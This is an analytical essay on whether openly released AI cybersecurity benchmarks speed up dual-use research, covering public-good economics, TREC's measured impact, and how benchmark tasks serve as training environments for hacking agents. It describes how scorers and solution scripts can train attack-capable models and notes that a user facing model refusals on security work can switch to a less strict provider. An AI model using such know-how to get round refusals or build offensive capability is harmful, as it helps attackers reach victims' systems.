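# Open AI benchmarks as a public good and their effect on the pace of dual-use research

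## What a benchmark release contains and why it is a public good

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which many groups use to compare their systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) benchmarks test abilities ranging from reading handwritten digits to finding security holes in software. Many publishers release their benchmarks openly by putting the tasks, the documentation and the scorer (the program or rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded) online for anyone to download. Some of the abilities tested are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for protection or ordinary benefit and also for serious harm. An open benchmark for such an ability lets everyone see how good the systems have become. It may also help the systems improve sooner and spread the ability to people who would otherwise have got it later or not at all.

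The clearest examples come from software security. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) uses 40 challenges from four hacking competitions to test AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, read the output and decide what to do next. In these capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, a contestant breaks into a prepared system to recover a hidden string, the flag. One challenge involves a small website that protects its login with one-time passwords. The agent gets a short instruction and a copy of the site's source code. It has to notice that one file reveals a username and password, find a programming mistake in the code that checks the one-time passwords, and use both against the running site, where the real flag is stored. It scores 1 if it submits the right string and 0 otherwise.

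The publisher of such a benchmark can release seven things. The tasks are the instructions and starter files. The environment is the set of software containers (isolated compartments on a computer, each with its own files and programs) in which the agent works and the vulnerable site runs. The scorer comes with an answer key, which in Cybench consists of the flags and a solution script for every task. Each script carries out the whole break-in, so that an automatic check can confirm that the task is solvable. The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, runs it on the tasks and records the attempts. Baseline results are the scores that the publisher obtained before release. In Cybench, the best of eight models solved 17.5% of the tasks, and none solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Those figures date from 2024 and don't describe current systems.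 There may also be a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) counts among the defining components of a benchmark.

How much the answer key reveals depends on the scorer. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects, all of which the maintainers had patched at least three months before the benchmark was built. The agent reads a description of a flaw and must write an input that triggers it. The scorer runs this input on the program before and after the patch, and the attempt counts only if the unpatched version crashes and the patched one does not. The answer key is therefore an input known to crash real, if outdated, software.

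Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileCybench*, did away with the need for a known flaw. Their scorer for 13 Android applications consists of 495 probes, each of which checks whether one security property still holds after the attack. One application can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so one probe checks whether some other app has managed to change the phone's recorded location. A probe can catch a flaw that nobody knew of when its author wrote it. Such a scorer stays useful outside the benchmark, to a maintainer who has to sort bug reports and presumably to an attacker who wants to know whether an exploit works. (The MobileCybench team published the probes and held back the agents' working exploits.)

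Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching an output to the key, and the procedure for combining marks into one score. The design is the account of what the builder wants to measure and the evidence that the scores measure it. A publisher can release one and keep the other confidential. The College Board, for example, keeps the live questions of the SAT, the American college admission test, confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. This list of content fits tests made of questions and answers. In a hacking benchmark, the written question may be a single line and nearly all of the task may be in the vulnerable server, so the environment has to count as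 content too.

### The builder pays and others gain

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else (it is non-rival) and nobody can keep others from using it (it is non-excludable). *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that a well-made benchmark has both properties once it serves as a public standard.

Non-rival use is easy to observe. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran Cybench with its own settings almost two years after the benchmark's release, using the version in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-to-run tests from the UK AI Security Institute. The developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM, three competing families of models, have all used CyberGym in their published evaluations without limiting one another's use of it.

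A benchmark becomes non-excludable only when it is published. Until then, the builder can keep it in-house or choose a gated release, with access only for vetted users or under agreed conditions. Zhang and colleagues mention CTF evaluations by OpenAI and by the UK institute that were not open-source, so others could not readily run them. The builder can publish a closed benchmark at any time but can hardly withdraw it afterwards, because others already have copies.

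Goods of this kind tend to be scarce. The MobileCybench team spent about 30 hours on the probes for each application, or about 390 hours in all, even with AI coding help. To evaluate agents on CyberGym, Wang and colleagues spent more than 40,000 US dollars on commercial model fees and used 1,000 hours of time on high-end graphics processors. A later user can download the data and code for free and pays about 3,000 dollars for one full run.

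Esposito and Zhang put the argument into a small model. Let $I$ be the investment in a benchmark, $B$ its validity (how precisely its scores reflect the real quality of systems), $V(B)$ the value of that validity to society and $C(I)$ the cost. Society does best when the last unit of investment brings in exactly what it costs:

$$V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I)$$

A private builder captures only a share $\alpha$ of the value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and therefore stops earlier, where

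$$\alpha V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the builder quits at a point where another dollar of work would still be worth ten dollars to the public.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that $\alpha$ is below 1, and the model does not establish how large the shortfall is in practice. For AI security it does not look enormous. Wang and colleagues compare CyberGym with six other benchmarks in the field, all from 2024 and 2025. Academic credit evidently motivates part of the work, and grants fund more of it. The US National Science Foundation supported CyberGym, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supported Cybench and MobileCybench. Esposito and Zhang could reply that the number of benchmarks is the wrong measure, because they expect a shortage of hard, valid tasks, which only a few experts can write and which lose their value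 as systems improve.

That loss of value has two causes, saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates systems. Current methods correctly read about 99.87% of the digits in MNIST, a classic test of handwriting recognition, so researchers now learn very little from the score. Contamination occurs when benchmark content gets into a model's training data, which can raise the model's score without raising its ability. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a task's ability to distinguish systems falls in direct proportion to this exposure. Contamination makes the label "public good" a little too generous, because although downloading a benchmark takes nothing from anyone else, training on it makes the scores less reliable for other people.

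### No exclusion of users, no exclusion of misusers

Non-excludability is the main difficulty when a benchmark measures a dual-use capability. The publisher cannot exclude people who would misuse the benchmark, and a criminal group can download it as cheaply as a university can.

Esposito and Zhang's model has no term for harm. Adding one changes the result. Suppose that a benchmark also brings about harm $D(B)$, and that the builder bears, or takes to heart, only a share $\beta$ of it. From society's point of view the builder then invests too much whenever

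$$(1-\beta)\,D'(B) > (1-\alpha)\,V'(B)$$

The world has too many open hacking benchmarks if the additional harm to others from releasing them outweighs the additional benefit to others. Whether it has too many or too few is an empirical question, and answering it takes more than the public-good argument.

Benchmark builders know their releases could be misused and often publish anyway. Zhang and colleagues released Cybench partly because agents at the time could not complete difficult tasks, which limited the danger, and because other groups had already released similar code, which made the added risk small. They also cited a 2015 argument by Rad that restrictions hurt the law-abiding more than the malicious, who can find equivalents on black markets. *HackWorld* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on web applications, also cites earlier releases of similar frameworks as a reason for its own release,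 and the MobileCybench team followed Cybench's example.

The first of these reasons looks weaker now, because building and running MobileCybench turned up 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities in real applications, 12 of which maintainers had validated by the time of publication. The appeal to precedent has a different weakness, which is that each team can truthfully call its own addition small while no team is accountable for the combined effect. Rad's point about substitutes is the most serious of the three, but its strength will vary from case to case because it depends on what would have happened had the benchmark not been published.

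Model providers can still exclude some attackers, because an attacker needs a capable model as well as a benchmark. In the MobileCybench runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of cases and Opus 5 in 42.4%, although the researchers had verified access for security work. The available transcripts of the other three agents showed no refusals. A determined user can therefore switch models, so this exclusion works only as well as the least strict provider allows.

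### How shared testing began

Researchers were sharing tests long before this worry arose. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles in his 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters and mailed his data to other researchers. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon compiled 1,400 abstracts from aerospace journals and 200 queries, which Soboroff, in *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*, describes as perhaps the first dataset for measuring search. Later collections stayed small until the early 1990s because each group had to pay for its own. The US standards agency NIST then took over that cost through its TREC programme, using public money, the textbook remedy for an under-supplied public good.

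The type of benchmark that shaped modern AI research grew out of disappointment at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA had spent years funding AI research that promised a lot, and it needed a way to tell whether the field was making progress. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work it supported, assigned students to build a significant part of a visual system in a single summer. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the solution to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, who from the mid-1980s pushed for quantitative tests in speech recognition and machine translation.

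The result was the common task framework, which has three parts:

1. a public set of training data, with the correct answer attached to each example;
2. a group of enrolled competitors, who all try to infer from these data a rule that predicts the answers;
3. a neutral scorer, who runs the competitors' rules on test data that they have never seen.

A benchmark depends most on its hidden data, or held-out set. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that a score supports a conclusion about new cases only if the test data are independent of the system being tested. If the system has trained on the test data, its score may reflect memorization.

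Cybench keeps the first two parts only loosely and drops the third, the referee. Anyone can download the tasks, scorer and answers, run the test themselves and announce the result. This makes the benchmark easy to use and check, but it also lets developers train on every task and gives the solutions to people who have no intention of competing.

### Three effects of a release

Arguments about open benchmarks often run together three effects that need different evidence.

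One possible effect of releasing a benchmark is that the whole field progresses faster, so the best systems reach a given level earlier than they would have without it. Zhang and colleagues granted in 2024 that releasing Cybench might "accelerate development of stronger cybersecurity agents". Showing this effect requires comparing the pace of research with an estimate of what it would have been without the benchmark.

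A release can also spread an ability, so that more people can do what experts already could, even though the best systems have not improved. The ethics statement of *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks, warns that misuse could come to require less expertise. Evidence of spread would show who picked up the material and what they could do before they had it.

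The remaining effect is that developers, defenders and governments form more accurate beliefs about what systems can do. Zhang and colleagues hoped that Cybench would give policymakers systematic information that governments often lack. Publishing a score does not guarantee more accurate beliefs, however. Raji and colleagues criticise researchers for treating results on a few convenient datasets as progress in "general" language understanding or vision, which is a failure of benchmark design even when the content is sound.

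Each effect can occur without the others. A company may train its model on an open benchmark and keep the model private, which advances the field's best system without spreading its capabilities. A solution script may teach a beginner what every professional already knows. An evaluator may publish a secret test's design and scores, which adds to knowledge but gives developers little to train on and attackers little to copy. One effect can also lead to another. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark that covers both finding and repairing flaws, warns that the work may advance what agents can do and that the same capabilities could then make attacks easier for others. In that case, the capabilities would spread through the improved model, and attackers would not need to have seen the benchmark.

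Of the parts of a release, tasks with an automatic scorer contribute most directly to progress, because developers can train a model on them by rewarding each success. Solution scripts and harnesses contribute more to spread, and baseline results and design documents to knowledge. These matches are rough, because most parts have more than one use. For example, Wang and colleagues took the CyberGym set-up, left out the descriptions of known flaws, and ran agents on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects. They confirmed 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities and reported them to the maintainers. A less scrupulous user who downloaded the same set-up would have no obligation to report what they found.

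## How a shared test speeds up research

TREC, the programme for testing search systems that NIST began in 1992, is one of the few benchmarks whose effect on research anyone has tried to measure. NIST commissioned RTI International, a research institute, to estimate the programme's economic value. For *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) interviewed and surveyed researchers who used the tests. The interviews also show fairly concretely how a shared test saves time.

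### How a test saves time

To test a search method, a researcher needs documents, queries, and someone's judgement of which documents answer which query. Before 1991, the largest such test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents, too few to show how well a method would work on a real archive. Building a bigger one meant gathering the documents, paying for copyright and storage, and finding people to judge relevance. Assembling the documents alone could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The first TREC collection had about 750,000 documents, and research groups that used it could spend their time on search methods instead of test data. David Aha, then a graduate student, did something similar for machine learning when he put several datasets online as the UCI repository. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how public datasets then became the normal way to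 test a learning method.

A shared collection also makes results comparable. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) draws on interviews with senior language researchers, who recall when groups would show a small demonstration and the audience would decide whether it was impressed. One described the performance metric of the time as "Oh my God it does that?" A demonstration proves that something is possible, but two demonstrations on different examples can't show which approach is better.

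A shared test speeds up research in large part by showing researchers what doesn't work. Researchers rarely publish their failures, so other groups repeat them. At the annual TREC workshops, participants compared scores on the same task and talked openly about where their systems had gone wrong. A representative of a fairly large search company told Rowe and colleagues that he had avoided several lines of research because others had already shown they were unpromising.

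This only helps if the test correctly identifies bad ideas. *Position* (2026), an argument against judging machine learning papers by their scores, cites work by Dehghani and colleagues on the "benchmark lottery", in which the winning method often depends on which test set the field happens to use. It also cites evidence that chance variation between training runs can be larger than a reported gain. A popular but noisy test could therefore make a whole field abandon a good idea at once, which would slow research.

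Newcomers benefit too, because they can start without a laboratory's private data or contacts. Of the 61 academics who answered the TREC survey, 67% believed that more people were taking graduate degrees in the field because of the programme. In about 1994, Eric Brewer, an assistant professor at Berkeley, was looking for people who knew about search. He asked Hal Varian, an economist there, who sent him to a colleague. The colleague pointed him to a formula that the retired researcher William Cooper had published at TREC, and Brewer built the Inktomi search engine on it.

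A benchmark score lets funders compare projects without understanding how each one works. Older researchers who work on language recall "patient money" from DARPA, which came without required deliverables. Scores also influence other rewards. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) observes that record scores still weigh heavily in which papers get accepted. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the literature on AI evaluation, collects studies of companies that use scores to attract customers and investors. Money and talent then go to work on whatever the benchmark measures, which speeds up that work and presumably takes resources away from other work.

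### The price of a world without TREC

Rowe and colleagues compared the actual history of search research with a counterfactual in which neither NIST nor any other public agency had supported TREC. They first planned to ask researchers what extra costs they would have faced without that support. In preliminary interviews, people found this very hard to answer. Some company researchers said they would have had to pursue different research altogether, and some interviewees thought whole companies might never have existed.

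The team therefore asked people how much TREC had been worth to them. Economists call this method contingent valuation and use it for things without a market price, such as clean air. The online survey got 404 responses, and the analysis uses the 93 from people who said they worked for US organisations. Another 153 respondents worked abroad, and 158 did not give their employer's name or location. Of the 93, 28 were at private companies and 61 at universities. Each person's estimate stood for the whole organisation's benefit.

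The question took the form of a bidding game. The survey software valued a researcher's year at about $146,000, twice the average annual wage of a software production worker. For a company whose ten search researchers had used TREC for ten years, it would have taken half that value for each researcher, added $200,000 a year for what membership of a data consortium would cost a company, and multiplied the total by ten years. The respondent would then have seen a question like "Did TREC contribute at least $9.3 million of value to your research?" The software asked about a higher sum after a yes and a lower one after a no. The lowest sum offered to this company would have been $2 million, and only a respondent who rejected it could enter a smaller figure of their own.

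For organisations that had not answered, the team assumed the same benefit per dollar of research spending. The totals, in 2009 dollars for the years 1991 to 2009, are:

| | Organisations that answered | Extrapolated to the whole US field |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $105.1M | $153.0M |
| Cost of the programme | $29.0M | $29.0M |
| Cost of attending workshops | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Net benefit | $75.1M | $123.0M |
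| Benefits, discounted at 7% a year | $53.3M | $80.7M |
| Costs, discounted at 7% a year | $15.9M | $15.9M |
| Ratio of benefits to costs | 3.35 | 5.07 |

One passage in the report gives the programme's cost as $41.7 million, but the yearly figures add up to $29.0 million, and the ratios are based on that total. Government bodies other than NIST and DARPA, including the National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency, paid about $10.1 million of the cost. Better text search was evidently important to intelligence agencies as well as to librarians, and the agencies were willing to pay for an open benchmark to get it.

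The study's main weakness is that it asked users to estimate the value themselves. Few people know what a free resource has been worth to their employer over a decade or more, and a large opening bid gives them a hint. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this starting-point bias and say that their design could not control for it. They also recruited respondents through the mailing lists of TREC and a professional society for search research, and all but two of the 93 said they had used the test collections. Rowe and colleagues call the sample "somewhat biased", which seems an understatement. The extrapolated column makes the problem worse by assuming that organisations that did not respond gained just as much. NIST still quoted the ratios in its own slides.

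Even so, if the organisations that answered had overstated their benefits threefold, their gains alone would still have covered the costs. The totals also leave out any benefit to people who only used a search engine. I would be surprised if TREC had been a bad use of $29 million.

The $153 million estimate of TREC's benefits is limited evidence of whether TREC made research faster, because it mainly measures money saved. Companies account for about $126 million of it. In follow-up interviews, people from companies said they had mostly added up what it would have cost them to reach the same quality on the same schedule without TREC, so they treated the pace of progress as fixed. Academics had no extra money to spend, so they mostly thought about the time they would have wasted.

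### How many years sooner?

One part of the survey does bear on speed. It asked respondents to imagine using a 2009 search engine to search the web of 1999 on a 1999 computer, which takes faster hardware out of the comparison. On average, they thought that people could find what they needed "215% faster" than with a 1999 engine, and they credited TREC with enabling 32% of that improvement. (The report explains "215% faster" as taking about half the time. Strictly speaking, something 215% faster takes less than a third of the time, so the authors seem to have meant 2.15 times as fast.)

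A share of progress can be turned into a number of years with one more assumption. Suppose that search improved by the same amount every year from 1999 to 2009, and that 32% of each year's improvement was due to TREC. Without TREC, the field would have moved at 68% of its actual speed and reached the 2009 level after

$$\frac{10}{1-0.32} = \frac{10}{0.68} \approx 14.7 \text{ years.}$$

By this estimate, TREC brought the search engines of 2009 forward by 4.7 years, but the result depends on the assumptions. If search engines improved by a constant percentage each year, the head start drops to about 3.3 years. If they improved by a constant amount each year but TREC was responsible for only 10% of the progress, it drops to about 13 months.

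The 32% estimate may be too high. It came mostly from TREC users, who knew more about what they had gained from the programme than about what engineers inside the search companies were doing. Rowe and colleagues call the estimate "highly subjective" and leave it out of their dollar totals. Varian, by then Google's chief economist and generally an admirer of the programme, told them that TREC had mattered less for web search from the early 2000s on, because its collections had not kept up with the amounts of data that search companies were using. That period covers most of the decade in question. Rowe and colleagues also estimate that, without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching the web over the decade. This figure is best read as a ceiling, because it relies on the same 32% and applies the whole ten-year improvement to every hour of searching, including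 the hours in 1999.

The calculation also assumes that nobody would have built a substitute. If another organisation had released an equally good test after $d$ years, and the field had then returned to full speed, the field would have lost only $s \times d$ years, where $s$ is the share of progress due to the test. With a share of 32% and a gap of three years, the delay is about one year. An extremely useful test can therefore bring progress forward by very little if an equally useful one was about to appear. Rowe and colleagues say that no other organisation or government was working on the problem when TREC began, so the gap might have been long for TREC. For Cybench it might have been very short, because similar code was already in circulation.

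Other evidence relies less on opinion. The RTI report cites a 1997 paper by Chris Buckley, Amit Singhal and Mandar Mitra, who tested each year's improvements by TREC participants on the original 1992 collection. Most systems had got significantly better, and their own system, SMART, had improved by 20% to 25% a year. Easier tests cannot explain these gains, because the collection stayed the same. But the paper did not compare TREC participants with groups that worked without TREC, and a system developed on TREC data may be especially well suited to a TREC collection.

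*Information about Information* (Link, Rowe and Wood, 2011) found that research organisations that use TREC's output have relatively better search performance. But good research groups are probably also the most likely to use good test data, so this association would appear even if using TREC's output had not improved their performance.

### ImageNet and CASP

People who believe that benchmarks drive progress usually cite ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017 it was used in an annual contest in which programs had to identify what a picture showed. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet achieved an error rate so low that it surprised most machine learning researchers, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025). They had known about deep neural networks for decades but mostly considered them too demanding for the computers available and lacking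 in theoretical elegance. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the pioneers of deep learning, later named the result as the catalyst for the shift to deep learning.

ImageNet changed minds about deep learning. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls that deep learning carried a stigma and that it took a striking result on a benchmark everybody understood to overcome it. He thinks that without such benchmarks, acceptance might have come many years later or still not have come. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* likewise describes the deep learning revolution of the 2010s as a triumph for benchmarking.

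I find the story of the changed minds convincing, but the claim of "many years" is much harder to establish. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* notes that graphics processors had just made large networks practical. They would have kept getting cheaper without ImageNet, and somebody might have produced a striking result in speech recognition or on another set of pictures a year or two later. ImageNet also supplied both a test and over a million labelled pictures for a network to learn from, so we can't tell from a history that credits "the benchmark" how much of the effect came from the competition and how much from the training data.

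The protein-structure contest CASP makes it easier to separate the effect of a shared test from the effect of shared training data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had wanted for decades to predict the shape from the chain. Every two years since 1994, CASP's organisers have given competitors the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Assessors then compare the predicted shapes with the real ones. The contest adds little training data, because competitors learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive more than twenty years older than CASP. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins with an accuracy close to that of laboratory methods.

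The field had a very good shared test in CASP for 26 years, yet progress was slow for long stretches of that time. The breakthrough had to wait until deep learning had matured elsewhere. CASP then gave a company with no history in the field a ready-made target, and structural biologists accepted the test's results almost at once. That probably saved years of argument, though nobody has measured how many.

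All three programmes withheld the answers during the competition. CASP's answers were unpublished, the ImageNet organisers did not release the labels of their test pictures, and NIST judged the TREC entries itself and published the relevance judgements later. The most famous examples of benchmarks speeding up research therefore used the common task framework, including its referee. They don't show that a release has to include the answer key, as Cybench's did, to speed up research.

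### Most benchmarks are not ImageNet

TREC, ImageNet and CASP are famous because they succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary benchmarks fare. Ott and colleagues tracked scores over time on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using data from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks, or 51%, had results from three or more points in time. For the rest, the website recorded only one or two rounds of results.

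Researchers also concentrate heavily on a few datasets. Among datasets whose first results date from 2018, the most popular fifth or so appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Across all years, the top 10% of datasets in language processing and the top 5% in vision appeared in as many papers as the rest.

Benchmarks are somewhat less neglected than these figures suggest. The authors checked a sample of papers by hand and estimated that the website captured only about a third of record-setting results. A company can also use a benchmark internally for years without publishing a score. But for the typical benchmark to be widely used, this unrecorded use would have to be heavily concentrated among the benchmarks that appear neglected.

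Ott and colleagues also compared 20 datasets that researchers used heavily with 20 that they had mostly ignored, to see what the popular ones had in common. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, and none of the others did. Half of the popular ones had a first or last author from a top company or university, compared with a fifth of the others. Popular datasets also tended to cover more kinds of task. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no visible difference. These results are only suggestive, because the study made seven comparisons among just 40 datasets, and well-known laboratories may simply build better datasets. Still, a dataset seems more likely to affect a field if a prominent group releases it with a leaderboard.

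The value of a test varied a lot even within TREC, where the organiser and format were the same. The programme had separate tracks for different search problems. Of the 61 respondents who had used the track on general one-off queries, 77% called it very important to their research. Of the 25 who had used the spam-filtering track, 16% called it very important and 44% called it not very important. An estimate of how much a benchmark speeds up research would have to average over differences of this size.

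### Did the test cause the progress?

When scores rise quickly after a benchmark appears, the benchmark may have sped up research, or somebody may have built it because the problem had just become solvable. A benchmark isn't much use if every system scores zero or every system passes, so builders have good reason to choose tasks where progress is about to happen.

There is some evidence that breakthroughs also produce benchmarks. Ott and colleagues found that new language benchmarks in 2020 concentrated on inference and reasoning, and they think this was probably because models had become more capable in those areas. The number of benchmarks in their data began to climb in 2013, the year after AlexNet, which fits that pattern. However, part of the rise may be due to the website they used covering recent work better than old work.

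Participants in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* dated the rise of benchmarks in language research to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when statistical methods were displacing hand-written rules and the field was growing rapidly. Some attributed the change to the arrival of people and methods from machine learning. Others thought benchmarks were a response to the field's growth, because the community had become too big for everyone to know everyone else's work and needed a new way to track progress.

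Funding makes it even harder to isolate a benchmark's effect. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that DARPA could make shared testing the norm because it had both the authority and the resources. When an agency announces a benchmark while paying research groups to work on the problem, later improvement could be due to the benchmark or the funding.

Ott and colleagues had enough data to group 1,079 progress curves, drawn from 654 benchmarks, by how the best score changed over time. In 460 cases the score grew fairly steadily, in 378 it came close to its highest level early and then barely moved, and in the remaining 241 it stayed flat for a while and then rose sharply. This last pattern suggests that the existence of a test is not enough to drive progress, because the test was available throughout the flat period. Ott and colleagues mention that methods often move between areas, for instance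 from vision to language processing and later back again. A sudden jump on one benchmark may well come from work on a different one.

A benchmark's effect on the pace of research is hard to measure, and I don't think this problem has a neat solution. Ideally, one would compare a field that had a benchmark with a similar field that did not, but without a shared test, the second field has no comparable scores to show its progress. Researchers could get around this by keeping old systems and later running them on a test their developers never saw, much as Buckley and his co-authors ran later methods on an old collection. They could also study a batch of tasks whose release order the organisers had chosen at random. I know of no study that has done either for a dual-use capability.

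The case for acceleration currently rests on a plausible mechanism, users' testimony and a few well-known histories. I think that is enough to believe that a widely adopted benchmark makes its field move faster, but not to say by how much, so a figure like 4.7 years is best treated as an illustration.

### Faster in one direction

A dominant benchmark also affects what a field works on. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) used interviews and computational analysis to study the history of AI research. They connect the rise of benchmarking with what they call an epistemic monoculture, in which nearly everybody works on ever-larger deep learning models. In their view, this concentration made remarkable achievements possible but held the field back on explaining what its systems do, preventing ethical harms and using less energy. *The Social Structure of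 Scientific Evaluation* contrasts AI with sciences that rely on peer review and citation, where agreement forms slowly and people weigh several qualities of a piece of work at once. A leaderboard lets researchers agree much sooner, but only about the one quality it measures.

The few people who choose the benchmarks therefore have a good deal of influence. An earlier study by Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster, described in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), found that a few high-profile organisations had introduced a large share of the widely used datasets, and that the imbalance had grown over time. Language processing was an exception, with more new datasets made for specific tasks. Commercial priorities may narrow research further. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites an estimate that industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11%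 in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and warns that this could crowd out models built for other aims.

This can be exaggerated. A field that concentrates on one problem may solve it sooner, and the solution may then help with many others, as deep learning did. Researchers who dislike the dominant test can also build their own, although, judging by the adoption figures, most will have trouble getting anyone to use it.

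For dual-use research, where a benchmark directs effort matters at least as much as how much it speeds up the work. A benchmark that gives points only for breaking into software draws effort towards attack and gives no credit to a group that finds a better way to repair flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* scores repairs as well as discoveries, so a team that wants a high score has to work on both. If shared tests do pull money and talent towards whatever they measure, a benchmark's builders are partly choosing between attack and defence when they decide, before release, what earns points.

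## How a released benchmark becomes training material

Developers can use a task with an automatic scorer for training as well as testing. The model attempts the task many times, the scorer marks the successes, and a training step makes the successful behaviour more likely. A set of tasks used this way is called a training environment, and the files released as a benchmark can serve as one without changes. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the main security benchmarks and counted no training tasks in CyberGym. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) later trained a model on 260 CyberGym tasks and tested it on 200 others.

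### Practice with a scorer

The simplest method is to fine-tune a model on successful attempts. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a bit further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A developer collects many attempts, throws away the failures and trains the model to reproduce the rest. The attempts may come from a stronger model than the one being trained. The benchmark's scorer identifies the successful attempts, so an expert does not have to read every one.

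In reinforcement learning the model practises for itself, and failures count too. In one common version, the model attempts each task $G$ times. Attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, which in the simplest case is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the training software compares this reward with the average of the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Training then makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.125, so $A_i$ is 0.875 for each success and −0.125 for each failure. The updated model then attempts more tasks and may solve some that it couldn't before.

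If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of openly available models, describes training that uses a filter to drop such tasks. Each training step uses 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, about 25,000 attempts in all. The tasks cover coding, general office work, images and cybersecurity. During this training, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

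The best practice tasks are therefore those the model sometimes solves. Over 16 attempts, a task the model solves half the time almost always produces both successes and failures, while a task it solves 99% of the time produces both in only 15% of cases. Benchmark builders look for tasks in the same middle range, so a benchmark that measures current models well tends to be useful for training them too, and a saturated one is of little use for either.

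### How many tasks yield a success

Suppose a benchmark has $N$ tasks and a model solves each with probability $p$ per attempt. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The expected number of tasks that the model solves at least once is

$$N\left(1-(1-p)^k\right)$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving each of 500 tasks on any attempt would solve about 138 of them at least once in 16 attempts per task, and about 363 in 64. A benchmark on which the model scores only 2% could therefore supply a developer with hundreds of successful examples. This weakens one of the arguments for releasing Cybench, that agents at the time could not complete difficult tasks, because tasks an agent rarely solves can still be useful for improving it.

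The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that all tasks are equally hard, and unequal difficulty lowers the yield for any given average success rate. Suppose the model solves 100 of the 500 tasks 10% of the time and never solves the other 400. The average success rate is still 2%, but the model solves only about 81 tasks at least once in 16 attempts, because more of its successes are repeats on the easier tasks. With 64 attempts the number rises to nearly 100, and it can't go higher than 100 however many attempts are made.

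Real tasks vary widely in difficulty. In the CTF-Dojo project, two models made 12 attempts in total at each of 658 challenges and succeeded 1,006 times, an average success rate of about 13%. If the challenges had been equally hard, the models would have solved about 530 of them at least once, but they solved 274. Du and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempt 200 CyberGym tasks, and it solved 47 on the first try. With eight tries at each task, it would have solved about 177 if the tasks had been equally hard, but it solved 126.

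Developers have ways to get more out of the hard tasks. Zhuo and colleagues collected write-ups, in which contestants explain how they solved a challenge, and gave them to the models as hints with the flags removed. Only 150 of the 658 challenges had a matching write-up, but on average across the models they tested, the number of solved challenges rose from 168 to 217. The team also varied the surroundings of each challenge from one attempt to the next, for example by moving files and changing the flag. With four attempts per challenge, this raised the number that one model solved from 169 to 211. (Part of the benefit was that a fresh set-up sometimes repaired a challenge that had been misconfigured.)

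Partial credit also helps. Du and colleagues rewarded a model for reaching milestones on the way to a solution, so it could learn from an attempt that got only halfway.

### Old hacking contests as practice material

CTF-Dojo began with 658 challenges from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025, archived on pwn.college, a security teaching platform from Arizona State University. Many of the challenges need a running server, and setting one up can take an expert an hour. Zhuo and colleagues had a language model write the set-up files, which took half a second per challenge on average. Of the 658 challenges, 650 passed automatic checks in three separate runs. The lack of a working environment is evidently not much of an obstacle to training on a published challenge.

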